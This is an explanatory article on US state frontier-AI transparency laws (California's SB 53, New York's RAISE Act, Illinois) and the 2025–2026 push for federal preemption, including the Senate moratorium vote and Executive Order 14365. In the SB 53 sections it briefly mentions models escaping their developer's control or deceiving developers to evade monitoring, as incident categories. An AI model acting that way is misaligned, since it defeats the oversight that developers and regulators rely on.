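# Opponents of state AI transparency laws and the campaign for federal preemption

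## What state transparency laws require, and who opposes them

A handful of AI companies train what the industry calls frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Congress has passed no general law on the safety of these models, but some states have acted. Between September 2025 and July 2026, the governors of California, New York and Illinois each signed a frontier transparency law. These laws require developers of frontier models to disclose their safety plans and report serious incidents, but do not prescribe specific safety measures.

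A loose coalition of investors, federal officials, trade associations and policy analysts wants a single set of national rules to replace state AI transparency laws. Its members complain of what they call a "patchwork" of differing state AI laws that one company must obey at the same time. They propose preemption, in which federal law displaces state law.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. The full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a public database of AI laws. The law applies two tests of size to determine whom it covers.

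One test is how much computation went into training a model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a "frontier developer". The other test is revenue. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer", with extra duties, if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

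The law covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition includes only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. The law does not cover biased hiring software, deepfakes or chatbots that harm teenagers.

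Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must do the following:

- publish a short transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, with the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use and a way to contact the company;
- report critical safety incidents to the state;
- refrain from materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models;
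- refrain from silencing or punishing safety staff who raise an alarm.

Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". It must cover ten matters, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does then, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it manages risks from its internal use of the model. The company chooses its own danger thresholds and precautions, but failing to follow its published framework is a violation. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Its transparency reports must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, and by default it sends the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use every three months.

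Developers must report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law defines incidents narrowly. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. An incident can count without a victim only if a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, but the public gets an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027.

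The whistleblower provisions protect "covered employees", meaning those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

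Only large frontier developers face civil penalties under the act. The penalties run up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. A company that crosses the compute threshold with less than $500 million in revenue must publish and report, but it faces no civil penalty if it doesn't. However, an employee it punished could still sue it.

California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter. If a developer declares that it will follow the federal standard, the state will treat it as compliant, but breaking that standard then counts as breaking the state law. This option covers only incident reporting, so the requirements for frameworks and transparency reports stay in force unless federal law preempts them. The act also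 preempts city and county ordinances on catastrophic AI risk adopted from 2025 on, much as opponents want Congress to preempt state laws.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill than SB 53, and did so earlier, in June 2025. As passed in June, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, centrally barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning a hundred or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. New York's attorney general could have asked a court to block a release because the risk was too high, whereas SB 53 holds companies accountable for their disclosures and for keeping their own published commitments. The June bill also covered a broader range of reportable incidents, including the theft or escape of model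 weights even if nobody was hurt, as long as the event gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature rewrite it. In her memorandum, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger guardrails. In March 2026, Hochul signed the replacement, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which repeals the original article and follows SB 53 nearly word for word, including the ten matters that a framework must describe.

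| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Over 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million revenue | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost, plus some models distilled from these | As SB 53 |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
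| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | No |
| Federal stand-in for incident reports | Yes | No | Yes, with copies to the state |
| In force | January 2026 | Never took effect | January 2027 |

Parts of New York's law have no counterpart in California's. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the law. Every two years, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office that names their main owners. They must also share the office's operating costs. The office may write rules requiring additional reporting, so the two states' requirements could diverge further without another vote by New York's legislature.

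Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. Its law goes further than the other two by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. The whistleblower duties begin in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin a year later. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois.

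Law firms that advise the companies disagree about how consistent the three laws are. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an "emerging patchwork". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the same laws "substantially harmonized" and, in effect, a national compliance standard. The second description better fits the text of the California and New York laws, because their definitions match and a framework written for one state should need little change for the other. Companies have to do extra work to meet the separate deadlines and filing requirements, and to comply with Illinois's audits.

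### How SB 1047 drew investors in

The dispute began before these laws passed. In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, sponsored a stronger bill, SB 1047. It would have required outside audits and a means of shutting a model down, and it would have let the state sue developers whose models did grave harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz lobbied against it, according to The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*, an article openly hostile to the industry. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, arguing that it focused on hypothetical extreme risks and neglected demonstrable harms such as misinformation and discrimination.

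Andreessen Horowitz, which invests heavily in AI startups, argued instead that the bill would hold developers responsible for what other people did with their models. The firm said that a startup could not foresee every misuse, and that a developer that released its model weights for anyone to download could not prevent misuse. It also objected to thresholds that regulators could change. It wanted the law to punish harmful uses of AI rather than regulate how models are built.

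Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and convened a working group of experts, whose report shaped SB 53, according to the legislative history in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The new bill dropped the shutdown requirement, the mandatory audits and the liability for harm. Anthropic, one of the largest developers, endorsed it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes Newsom offering SB 53 to other states as a blueprint, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework".

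By late 2025, the provisions that had first brought investors into state politics were gone from California's law, but most of the opposition remained. The dispute was now largely about which government should write the rules. The sides do not divide neatly by party. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the sponsor of a similar bill in Michigan is a Republican.

### Preemption and the Commerce Clause

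Under the US Constitution, valid federal law prevails over state law that conflicts with it. Congress can say explicitly in a statute that it preempts, or overrides, state law. Courts can also infer preemption when a company could not obey both laws, or when Congress has regulated a field so thoroughly that it left no room for state law.

The effect of a federal rule on state laws depends on whether it is a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so a state may set a higher one. Federal nutrition label rules are mostly a ceiling, because a state may not require a different label. If Congress copied SB 53 into federal law as a floor, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline and Illinois its audits, but if Congress enacted the same text as a ceiling, both requirements would end.

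A moratorium forbids states to enforce their own AI laws for a set number of years, whether or not a federal rule replaces them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against one in 2025. Wiener told The New Republic that Congress usually preempts state law as part of a comprehensive federal scheme, and that a ban without one would end up in court. He also said that a president cannot nullify state law by executive order. An order can direct federal agencies to sue a state or withhold money, but preemption has to rest on a law passed by Congress.

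Opponents can also argue, without any new statute, that state laws violate the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and the Supreme Court has long inferred from this a limit on state law even where Congress has not acted. A state law that favours local firms over outsiders almost always fails. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a law that treats everyone alike fails only if its burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive relative to its local benefits.

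Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, set out Andreessen Horowitz's reading of the doctrine. They argue that inaction by Congress does not entitle states to pass sweeping AI laws, and that proposals in California and New York risk imposing out-of-state costs that far outweigh their in-state benefits. SB 53 treats Californian and other developers alike, so a challenge to it would probably have to rest on the balance of costs and benefits. Such a challenge would be hard to win after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states.

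### The opponents

The opponents agree that California and New York should not set national AI policy, but they agree much less about what the federal government should do.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, makes the most sweeping case against regulation. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) embraces accelerationism, the view that faster technological development is itself a public good and that most regulation does harm by slowing it. He wrote that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and likened deaths that AI could have prevented to a form of murder. He counted the precautionary principle and "tech ethics" among the enemies of progress. Read literally, the manifesto leaves little room for safety regulation by any government. Perault and Ramaswamy, on his firm's policy staff, make a more modest proposal, in which Congress would govern the national market for AI models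 and states would police harmful uses within their borders. The firm drew the same line between building and using AI when it opposed SB 1047.

David Sacks, a venture investor whom President Trump made his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, speaks for the officials who want a single national standard. He would accept federal rules if they displaced state rules on AI models, and has said that general state laws, such as those protecting children online, could survive. Trump's executive order of December 2025 justifies a single standard on the grounds that fifty regulatory regimes would make compliance harder, particularly for startups, according to the UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. The New Republic reported that an earlier draft of the order singled out SB 53 as a "burdensome disclosure and reporting law".

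Trade associations such as TechNet and Chamber of Progress represent mainly established technology companies, while the American Innovators Network, which is backed by Andreessen Horowitz, lobbies in the name of startups. These groups also want a uniform federal standard. They are mainly concerned with cost and predictability, and would tolerate a federal disclosure law if it also barred states from requiring more. The positions of individual companies can be harder to classify. OpenAI's top strategist, Chris Lehane, describes the state-by-state route as "reverse federalism", while the company's president helps fund Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend without limit on elections but may not coordinate with candidates) that campaigns for preemption. *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026) discusses Lehane's remark and the president's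 funding together.

Libertarian and free-market analysts have argued for preemption for longer than most. In 2024, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, proposed that Congress give AI a "learning period" free of new state rules, during which existing law would deal with harms. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, he warned Congress of more than 1,000 pending AI bills. That count covers AI legislation of every kind, so it doesn't measure how many frontier transparency laws a developer faces. By November 2026, Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, was open to light-touch federal regulation that addresses "core concerns".

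Some skeptics of regulation still support transparency requirements. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) is also a free-market think tank, but its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

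## The attempts to override state law in 2025

In May 2025, when Congress took up the idea of blocking state AI laws, no state had enacted a frontier transparency law. Opponents of state regulation made three attempts to override state laws by the end of the year. The Senate struck a ten-year moratorium from the budget bill, Republican leaders dropped a preemption clause from the annual defence bill, and President Trump signed an executive order in December.

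### The House moratorium

The moratorium was one section of Trump's tax and spending bill, which the House passed by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In the House version, the section gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise its computer systems, partly with AI. It also barred states, cities and counties for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. Automated decision systems included any process based on machine learning, statistics or data analytics that produced a score or recommendation to shape a human decision, so the ban reached far beyond frontier models.

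States could still have passed AI laws under the moratorium, but they would have had little reason to, because they could not have enforced them. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, made this point in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. The summary lists existing laws she expected the moratorium to block, including California's rules on disclosing training data and the right to opt out of automated profiling in 17 states.

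The House text exempted any provision of state law that carried a criminal penalty. It exempted other laws only if their main purpose and effect was to help people deploy AI, for instance by removing a legal obstacle or speeding up permits. These laws also could not impose requirements on AI design, performance, documentation or liability, unless federal law imposed them too or a general law applied them equally to comparable software without AI. Any fee had to be reasonable and based on cost.

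Frazier and Thierer (2025), two supporters of the moratorium, treated these conditions as separate exemptions in their guide *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, so that a general consumer protection law would survive. But the bill joined the conditions with "and". Read literally, it would have exempted a consumer protection law only if the law's main purpose was to promote AI. A court might have avoided that result by deciding that a general law does not "regulate" AI.

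The moratorium would have blocked a frontier transparency law on either reading, because such a law imposes documentation duties only on AI developers and enforces them with civil penalties. Frazier and Thierer cited New York's RAISE Act, then a bill, as an example of what the moratorium should prevent.

The House bill contained no federal safety rules to replace the state ones. Frazier and Thierer defended the omission, arguing that Congress had preempted state law without a substitute before, in the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998. The tax law is the better precedent, because the Telecommunications Act removed state barriers to competition but also had the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) write detailed rules for the industry.

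### The link to broadband money

Republicans put the moratorium in the budget bill because a budget bill can pass the Senate by simple majority under a procedure called reconciliation, while most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But under the Byrd Rule, any senator can object to provisions in a reconciliation bill that have no real effect on the budget. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes, and Republicans held 53 seats, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025).

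A plain ban on enforcing state laws was vulnerable to such an objection, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, made the ban a condition on federal spending. States would have to pause their AI laws to receive certain money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays for internet connections in poorly served areas. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Parliamentarian Rules in Favor of AI Moratorium* (2025) reported that the parliamentarian, who advises on the Senate's rules, accepted this version in June. The ban still lasted ten years, but the new text called it a "temporary pause", Axios (2025) reported.

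Senators disagreed about how much money a state would risk. Cruz's staff described an "optional $500 million state AI program" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text*. Cantwell warned that the moratorium condition endangered the whole $42.45 billion BEAD program. The government had already committed that money to the states, but they still needed federal approval to spend it. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* reported that the text would let the Commerce Department take back a state's existing share if the state accepted any of the new money and then broke the moratorium.

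*Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), by two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, predicted that courts would most likely adopt Cantwell's reading. It also found that the moratorium's text did not limit the penalty to a loss of funds. The text said that no participating state "may enforce" its AI laws, and courts had let airlines sue states over similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act. An AI company could therefore have sued to stop a participating state from enforcing its law, whatever the Commerce Department decided about the money. For a state that took the money, the condition would have worked much like ordinary preemption.

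### Who lobbied for and against it

The White House and Republican leaders in both chambers supported the moratorium. David Sacks and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promoted it, as did technology companies, their trade groups and venture capitalists, the Associated Press reported. OpenAI and Google had argued for blocking state regulation. At a Senate hearing in May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Cruz that he could hardly imagine how the company would comply with 50 different sets of rules.

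Almost all Democrats opposed the provision, as did unions, consumer groups and parents whose children had died after being harmed online. But opposition from the right mattered most to the outcome. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objected, and the activist Mike Davis went on Steve Bannon's show to attack what he called "AI amnesty" for large technology companies. Davis also said he had texted Trump advising him to stay neutral.

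Seventeen Republican Governors (2025) wrote to congressional leaders on 27 June. They praised the rest of the bill and shared its aim of American dominance in AI, but they asked Congress to remove the moratorium. They cited laws their states had passed, such as Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people and Utah's requirement that businesses disclose when a customer is dealing with AI. They wrote that the moratorium would suspend these protections for ten years while states waited for "as-yet-unwritten" federal rules. They also objected that Congress was burying such a large change in a budget bill without proper public debate.

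Forty state attorneys general also opposed the moratorium. Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's Republican attorney general, agreed that overregulation and Chinese competition were real risks. But he objected, in comments published by the Daily Caller News Foundation, that the moratorium's definitions were too broad. He feared it would threaten Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers against AI imitations of their voices, and the state's ability to deal with unforeseen harms.

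Neither the governors nor Skrmetti mentioned catastrophic risk or frontier models. They were defending laws on deepfakes, privacy and children, and their objections to this ban do not show what they thought of bills like SB 53.

### The compromise and the 99–1 vote

Republican senators Josh Hawley, Ron Johnson, Rand Paul and Marsha Blackburn were among the moratorium's firmest opponents, according to the Texas Tribune (2025). Four Republican votes were just enough to strike the provision if every senator outside the party also voted to strike it. With only three, the vote would be a 50–50 tie, and the amendment would fail.

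Cruz therefore negotiated with Blackburn, and on 29 June they announced a compromise. It cut the pause from ten years to five and exempted laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, and people's rights in their name, image and voice, provided those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Arnold and Bullock (2025) predicted that this test would cause a lot of litigation and argued that the drafters had failed to protect the laws they meant to exempt. A coalition of more than 130 organisations explained in a letter that many of these laws burdened AI systems by design, because legislators had written them specifically to deal with AI. Cantwell's staff excerpted the letter in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. The compromise had no exemption for laws on developers' safety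 disclosures.

Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day and joined Cantwell in proposing an amendment to strike the whole provision. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 after 4 a.m. on 1 July. Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, reported that Cruz also voted for the amendment, after claiming that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it.

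The tally does not show near-unanimous support for state AI laws, though opponents of preemption often cite it as proof. By the time of the vote, Republican leaders knew that they lacked the numbers and had given up on the provision, according to Perrigo and Chow (2025), in *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation*. Supporters had nothing to gain by voting to keep it. Cruz acknowledged that a lot of senators wanted to avoid voting on the question, according to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*. Even the lone vote to keep the moratorium, cast by Thom Tillis of North Carolina, is weak evidence of support for it, because a person with knowledge of the matter told Perrigo and Chow that the vote may have been a mistake.

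The vote shows that the moratorium's backers could not hold a majority together, even with White House support and only 50 votes needed to block the amendment. It does not show how many senators would have supported preemption combined with federal rules. Blackburn, whose defection decided the outcome, was open to that combination. In a statement reproduced in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025), she objected to blocking the states before Congress had passed "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and online privacy.

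The Carnegie Endowment compared the dispute to the years-long one over data privacy, in which states passed their own laws, Republicans in Congress pressed to preempt them, and the federal bills failed because of disagreement over preemption.

### The defence bill

Sacks and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, led a new push for preemption in the autumn. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, recounts in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* that by 17 November, House Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this bill every year to authorise military programs. Members are reluctant to vote it down, so leaders often attach unrelated measures that might fail alone.

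The defence bill was ordinary legislation rather than a reconciliation bill, so the Byrd Rule did not apply. Congress could have used it to preempt state law directly, without a link to broadband money. But the bill would also need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, including at least seven from outside the Republican Party.

California had by then enacted SB 53. In a letter of 21 November, the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, listed its new reporting requirements for frontier models among the protections that he said preemption would undermine, and he asked Congress to make any federal AI law "a floor, not a ceiling" (California Attorney General, 2025). House Democrats, also in a letter, called the plan a return of the "sweeping moratorium" that the Senate had rejected (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025).

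Trump publicly backed the plan, but his party was still divided. Hawley, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida spoke out against it. Republicans could not agree on language, and in early December their leaders left preemption out of the bill. Scalise said the effort would continue, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Neither chamber had voted on the proposal, so it is unclear whether it would have failed for lack of Republican votes or only for lack of Democratic ones.

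### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December 2025. The order calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and gives federal officials several ways to pressure the states until Congress passes one.

| Section | Who acts | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | Create a task force to challenge state AI laws | 30 days |
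| 4 | Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 90 days |
| 5 | Commerce Department | Make states with listed laws ineligible for some broadband money | 90 days |
| 5 | All agencies | Consider similar conditions on other grants | None |
| 6 | FCC | Begin a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard | 90 days after the list |
| 7 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when the ban on deceptive practices overrides state AI laws | 90 days |
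| 8 | Sacks and the president's science adviser | Draft a preemption bill for Congress | None |

The litigation task force's only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. It may argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful.

The funding condition revives, on a smaller scale, the idea the Senate struck out in July. It applies only to BEAD's "non-deployment funds", broadly the money left after a state has paid to build its networks. For other grants, agencies are to consider whether they may require a state either to have no conflicting AI law or to sign a binding agreement not to enforce one while it receives the money.

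Section 4 of the order bears directly on frontier transparency laws. It requires the Commerce Department's list to include any law that may compel developers to disclose or report information in a way that would violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to forbid it. A disclosure law belongs in that category only if its demands would be unconstitutional, but the department may also list other laws it considers onerous. The leaked draft had named SB 53, but the only state law the final order singles out is Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination.

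Section 6 of the order directs the FCC to consider a "reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that would preempt conflicting state laws. If the standard barred states from requiring more, it could displace much of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act require. The section also implies that the administration can accept some mandatory disclosure if a federal agency sets the terms. The America First Policy Institute, which supports the order, likewise wants a federal framework to treat transparency as a protection, like child safety, and to separate both from Colorado's "ideological mandates".

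The FTC's task concerns state laws that require developers to alter a model's "truthful outputs", on the theory that such laws force companies to deceive their customers. It has less to do with transparency laws such as SB 53, which does not require models to give particular answers.

Section 8 lists the kinds of state law that the draft bill must not override: child safety, most rules on data centres and computing infrastructure, the state's own purchase and use of AI, and "other topics as shall be determined". Safety disclosure by frontier developers is not on the list, though it could be added under the last item. These exceptions limit only what officials may propose to Congress. The sections on lawsuits, the Commerce Department's list and funding do not exempt child safety laws.

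### Why the order cannot cancel a state law

Preemption requires a federal statute, or a regulation that an agency issues under powers Congress has given it. Trump's order only instructs federal officials, so SB 53 remained fully enforceable after he signed it. Each part of the order depends on a power that someone other than the president holds or has granted.

The task force can file lawsuits, but only a judge can block a state law. The government would have to prove that the law violates the Constitution or a federal statute or regulation, not just that it conflicts with the order's policy.

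Congress has the power to attach conditions to federal grants and can delegate it to agencies. In 2018, a federal appeals court ruled that Trump could not withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration enforcement, because Congress had not authorised the condition. Officials defending the BEAD condition would need to find authority for it in the existing broadband statute. The Senate had already refused to write a similar condition into law. The order requires the condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

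Congress created the FCC to regulate communications by wire and radio, and no statute expressly gives it authority over AI models. The Supreme Court held in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) that a federal agency cannot preempt state law unless Congress has given it the power to act. The FTC has broad authority over deceptive business practices, but a policy statement only explains how the agency reads its statute, and courts need not agree.

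The order could still affect states without cancelling any of their laws. A legislature might drop a bill to protect the state's broadband funding or to avoid the cost of a federal lawsuit, even one the state would probably win.

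## The arguments against transparency laws, and how they hold up

### Fifty sets of rules

David Sacks said on a podcast in autumn 2025 that SB 53 was not bad by itself. He worried, MeriTalk reported, that each state would write its own reporting rules and deadlines, and that startups would have to track them all. He thought the result might be worse than in the European Union, which had at least tried to settle on one authority. "We're gonna have 50. They're gonna have one," he said. Day (2025), in *How California just got AI regulation all wrong*, made a related point for the American Innovators Network. A model built in California may serve hospitals in Texas, banks in New York and energy companies in Missouri, so one state's rules affect customers in all the others.

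By July 2026, only three states had frontier transparency laws, and two of those laws were nearly the same. Opponents usually cite a much larger count of AI bills. In *The Evidence Gap*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) counted more than 1,500 AI-related bills in 45 states by March 2026. Like Thierer's earlier count, theirs includes AI bills of every kind, and most bills never become law. Ramaswamy and Perault had also complained in 2025 that a developer cannot limit a safety disclosure to its risks in one state. That is true, but it also means that one document can serve several states.

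The predicted patchwork of state laws has mostly not happened so far, though Illinois's audits show that it still could. That risk is a reason to pass a good federal law, which many defenders of state laws also want. Riki Parikh of the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit, said in NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* that a federal standard would be better than a patchwork, but that the White House's proposal was too weak to replace the states' work. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Anthropic took a similar position in June 2026, when it asked Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks.

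### The cost to startups

A small company spends about as much to write a safety plan as a large one does, but has fewer people to write it. Perault and Ramaswamy note that many startups have no general counsel, while their largest competitors employ hundreds of lawyers. They cite a study of Europe's privacy law, which found that small companies' profits fell by 12% after the law passed, compared with less than 5% for large ones.

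Unlike SB 53, however, Europe's privacy law applies to companies of almost any size. A startup with $20 million in annual revenue and a model trained with 10^24 operations would have no obligations under the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), which starts at 10^26 operations, a hundred times as much. The act's $500 million revenue threshold would matter only if the startup first crossed the compute threshold.

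| Training compute | Revenue | Duties under SB 53 | Civil penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (the startup) | $20 million | None | None |
| 10^24 | $600 million | None | None |
| Over 10^26 | $20 million | Short transparency report, incident reports, no misleading statements, no retaliation against safety staff | None |
| Over 10^26 | $600 million | All of these, plus a published framework, risk summaries and an anonymous reporting channel | Up to $1 million per violation |

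Many startups adapt another company's model instead of training their own. SB 53 counts the original training run when determining whether a model is a frontier model, but it defines a frontier developer by how much computing power "the person has used, or intends to use". On the most natural reading, a startup that fine-tunes a downloaded model counts only its own computing power, so modifying a frontier model does not by itself make it a frontier developer.

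Sacks has a stronger case against a lower threshold. On 30 November 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal safety legislation, Sacks objected to a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that leading models use roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, so the rules would reach smaller developers, who would find the costs harder to absorb. He had criticised the same figure in October, when a draft bill by Anthropic was circulating in Congress. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

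The startup in the example would also fall below that threshold, by a factor of ten. But Sacks wrote "eventually", and a fixed threshold does cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. SB 53 has the same weakness, since its threshold is already about a tenth of the computing power he says leading models use. The revenue test reduces the problem by keeping the heavier duties off small companies. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to update the definitions, though the legislature would have to make any change.

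No company or agency appears to have published measured compliance costs for SB 53, which has been in force for less than a year. Ramaswamy and Perault acknowledge that courts rarely see systematic data on the costs or benefits of state AI laws, and they propose an anonymous portal where companies could report their costs. The largest cost estimate in their 2025 paper is for a different California bill, on discrimination by automated systems, which could cost local government agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year. For a bill much like SB 53, the Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note 1st Sub. H.B. 286* (2026) estimated the state's own costs at $105,000 a year, plus $54,800 at the start.

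The extra cost to the largest developers is probably modest. California's legislature found that they already published safety frameworks voluntarily, and SB 53 lets them include the required transparency report in the technical documents they release with a model.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means bending rules to favour the established firms they are meant to restrain. On 14 October 2025, replying to a post by Anthropic's Jack Clark, Sacks accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

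The dispute resumed in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker said on the podcast Sacks co-hosts that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic denied it. Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture, and Amodei replied on X that whether regulation helps incumbents "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". He said that Anthropic tried to propose rules that slowed frontier companies and gave smaller competitors an advantage, and that many of the rules it had supported exempted companies with low revenue or low training costs. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) summarises the exchange.

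SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, fits Amodei's description. Its heaviest duties and all its civil penalties fall on large developers such as Anthropic, whose annualized revenue Kahn put at $65 billion. Anthropic may well have had selfish reasons to support the law, but a law that affects almost no startups does little to protect Anthropic from competing with them.

The federal bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026 is better evidence for the charge. Politico obtained the draft in October, and Bot Mutiny summarised its report in *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The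 draft would also have preempted some state AI laws, although Sacks had blamed Anthropic for encouraging such laws.

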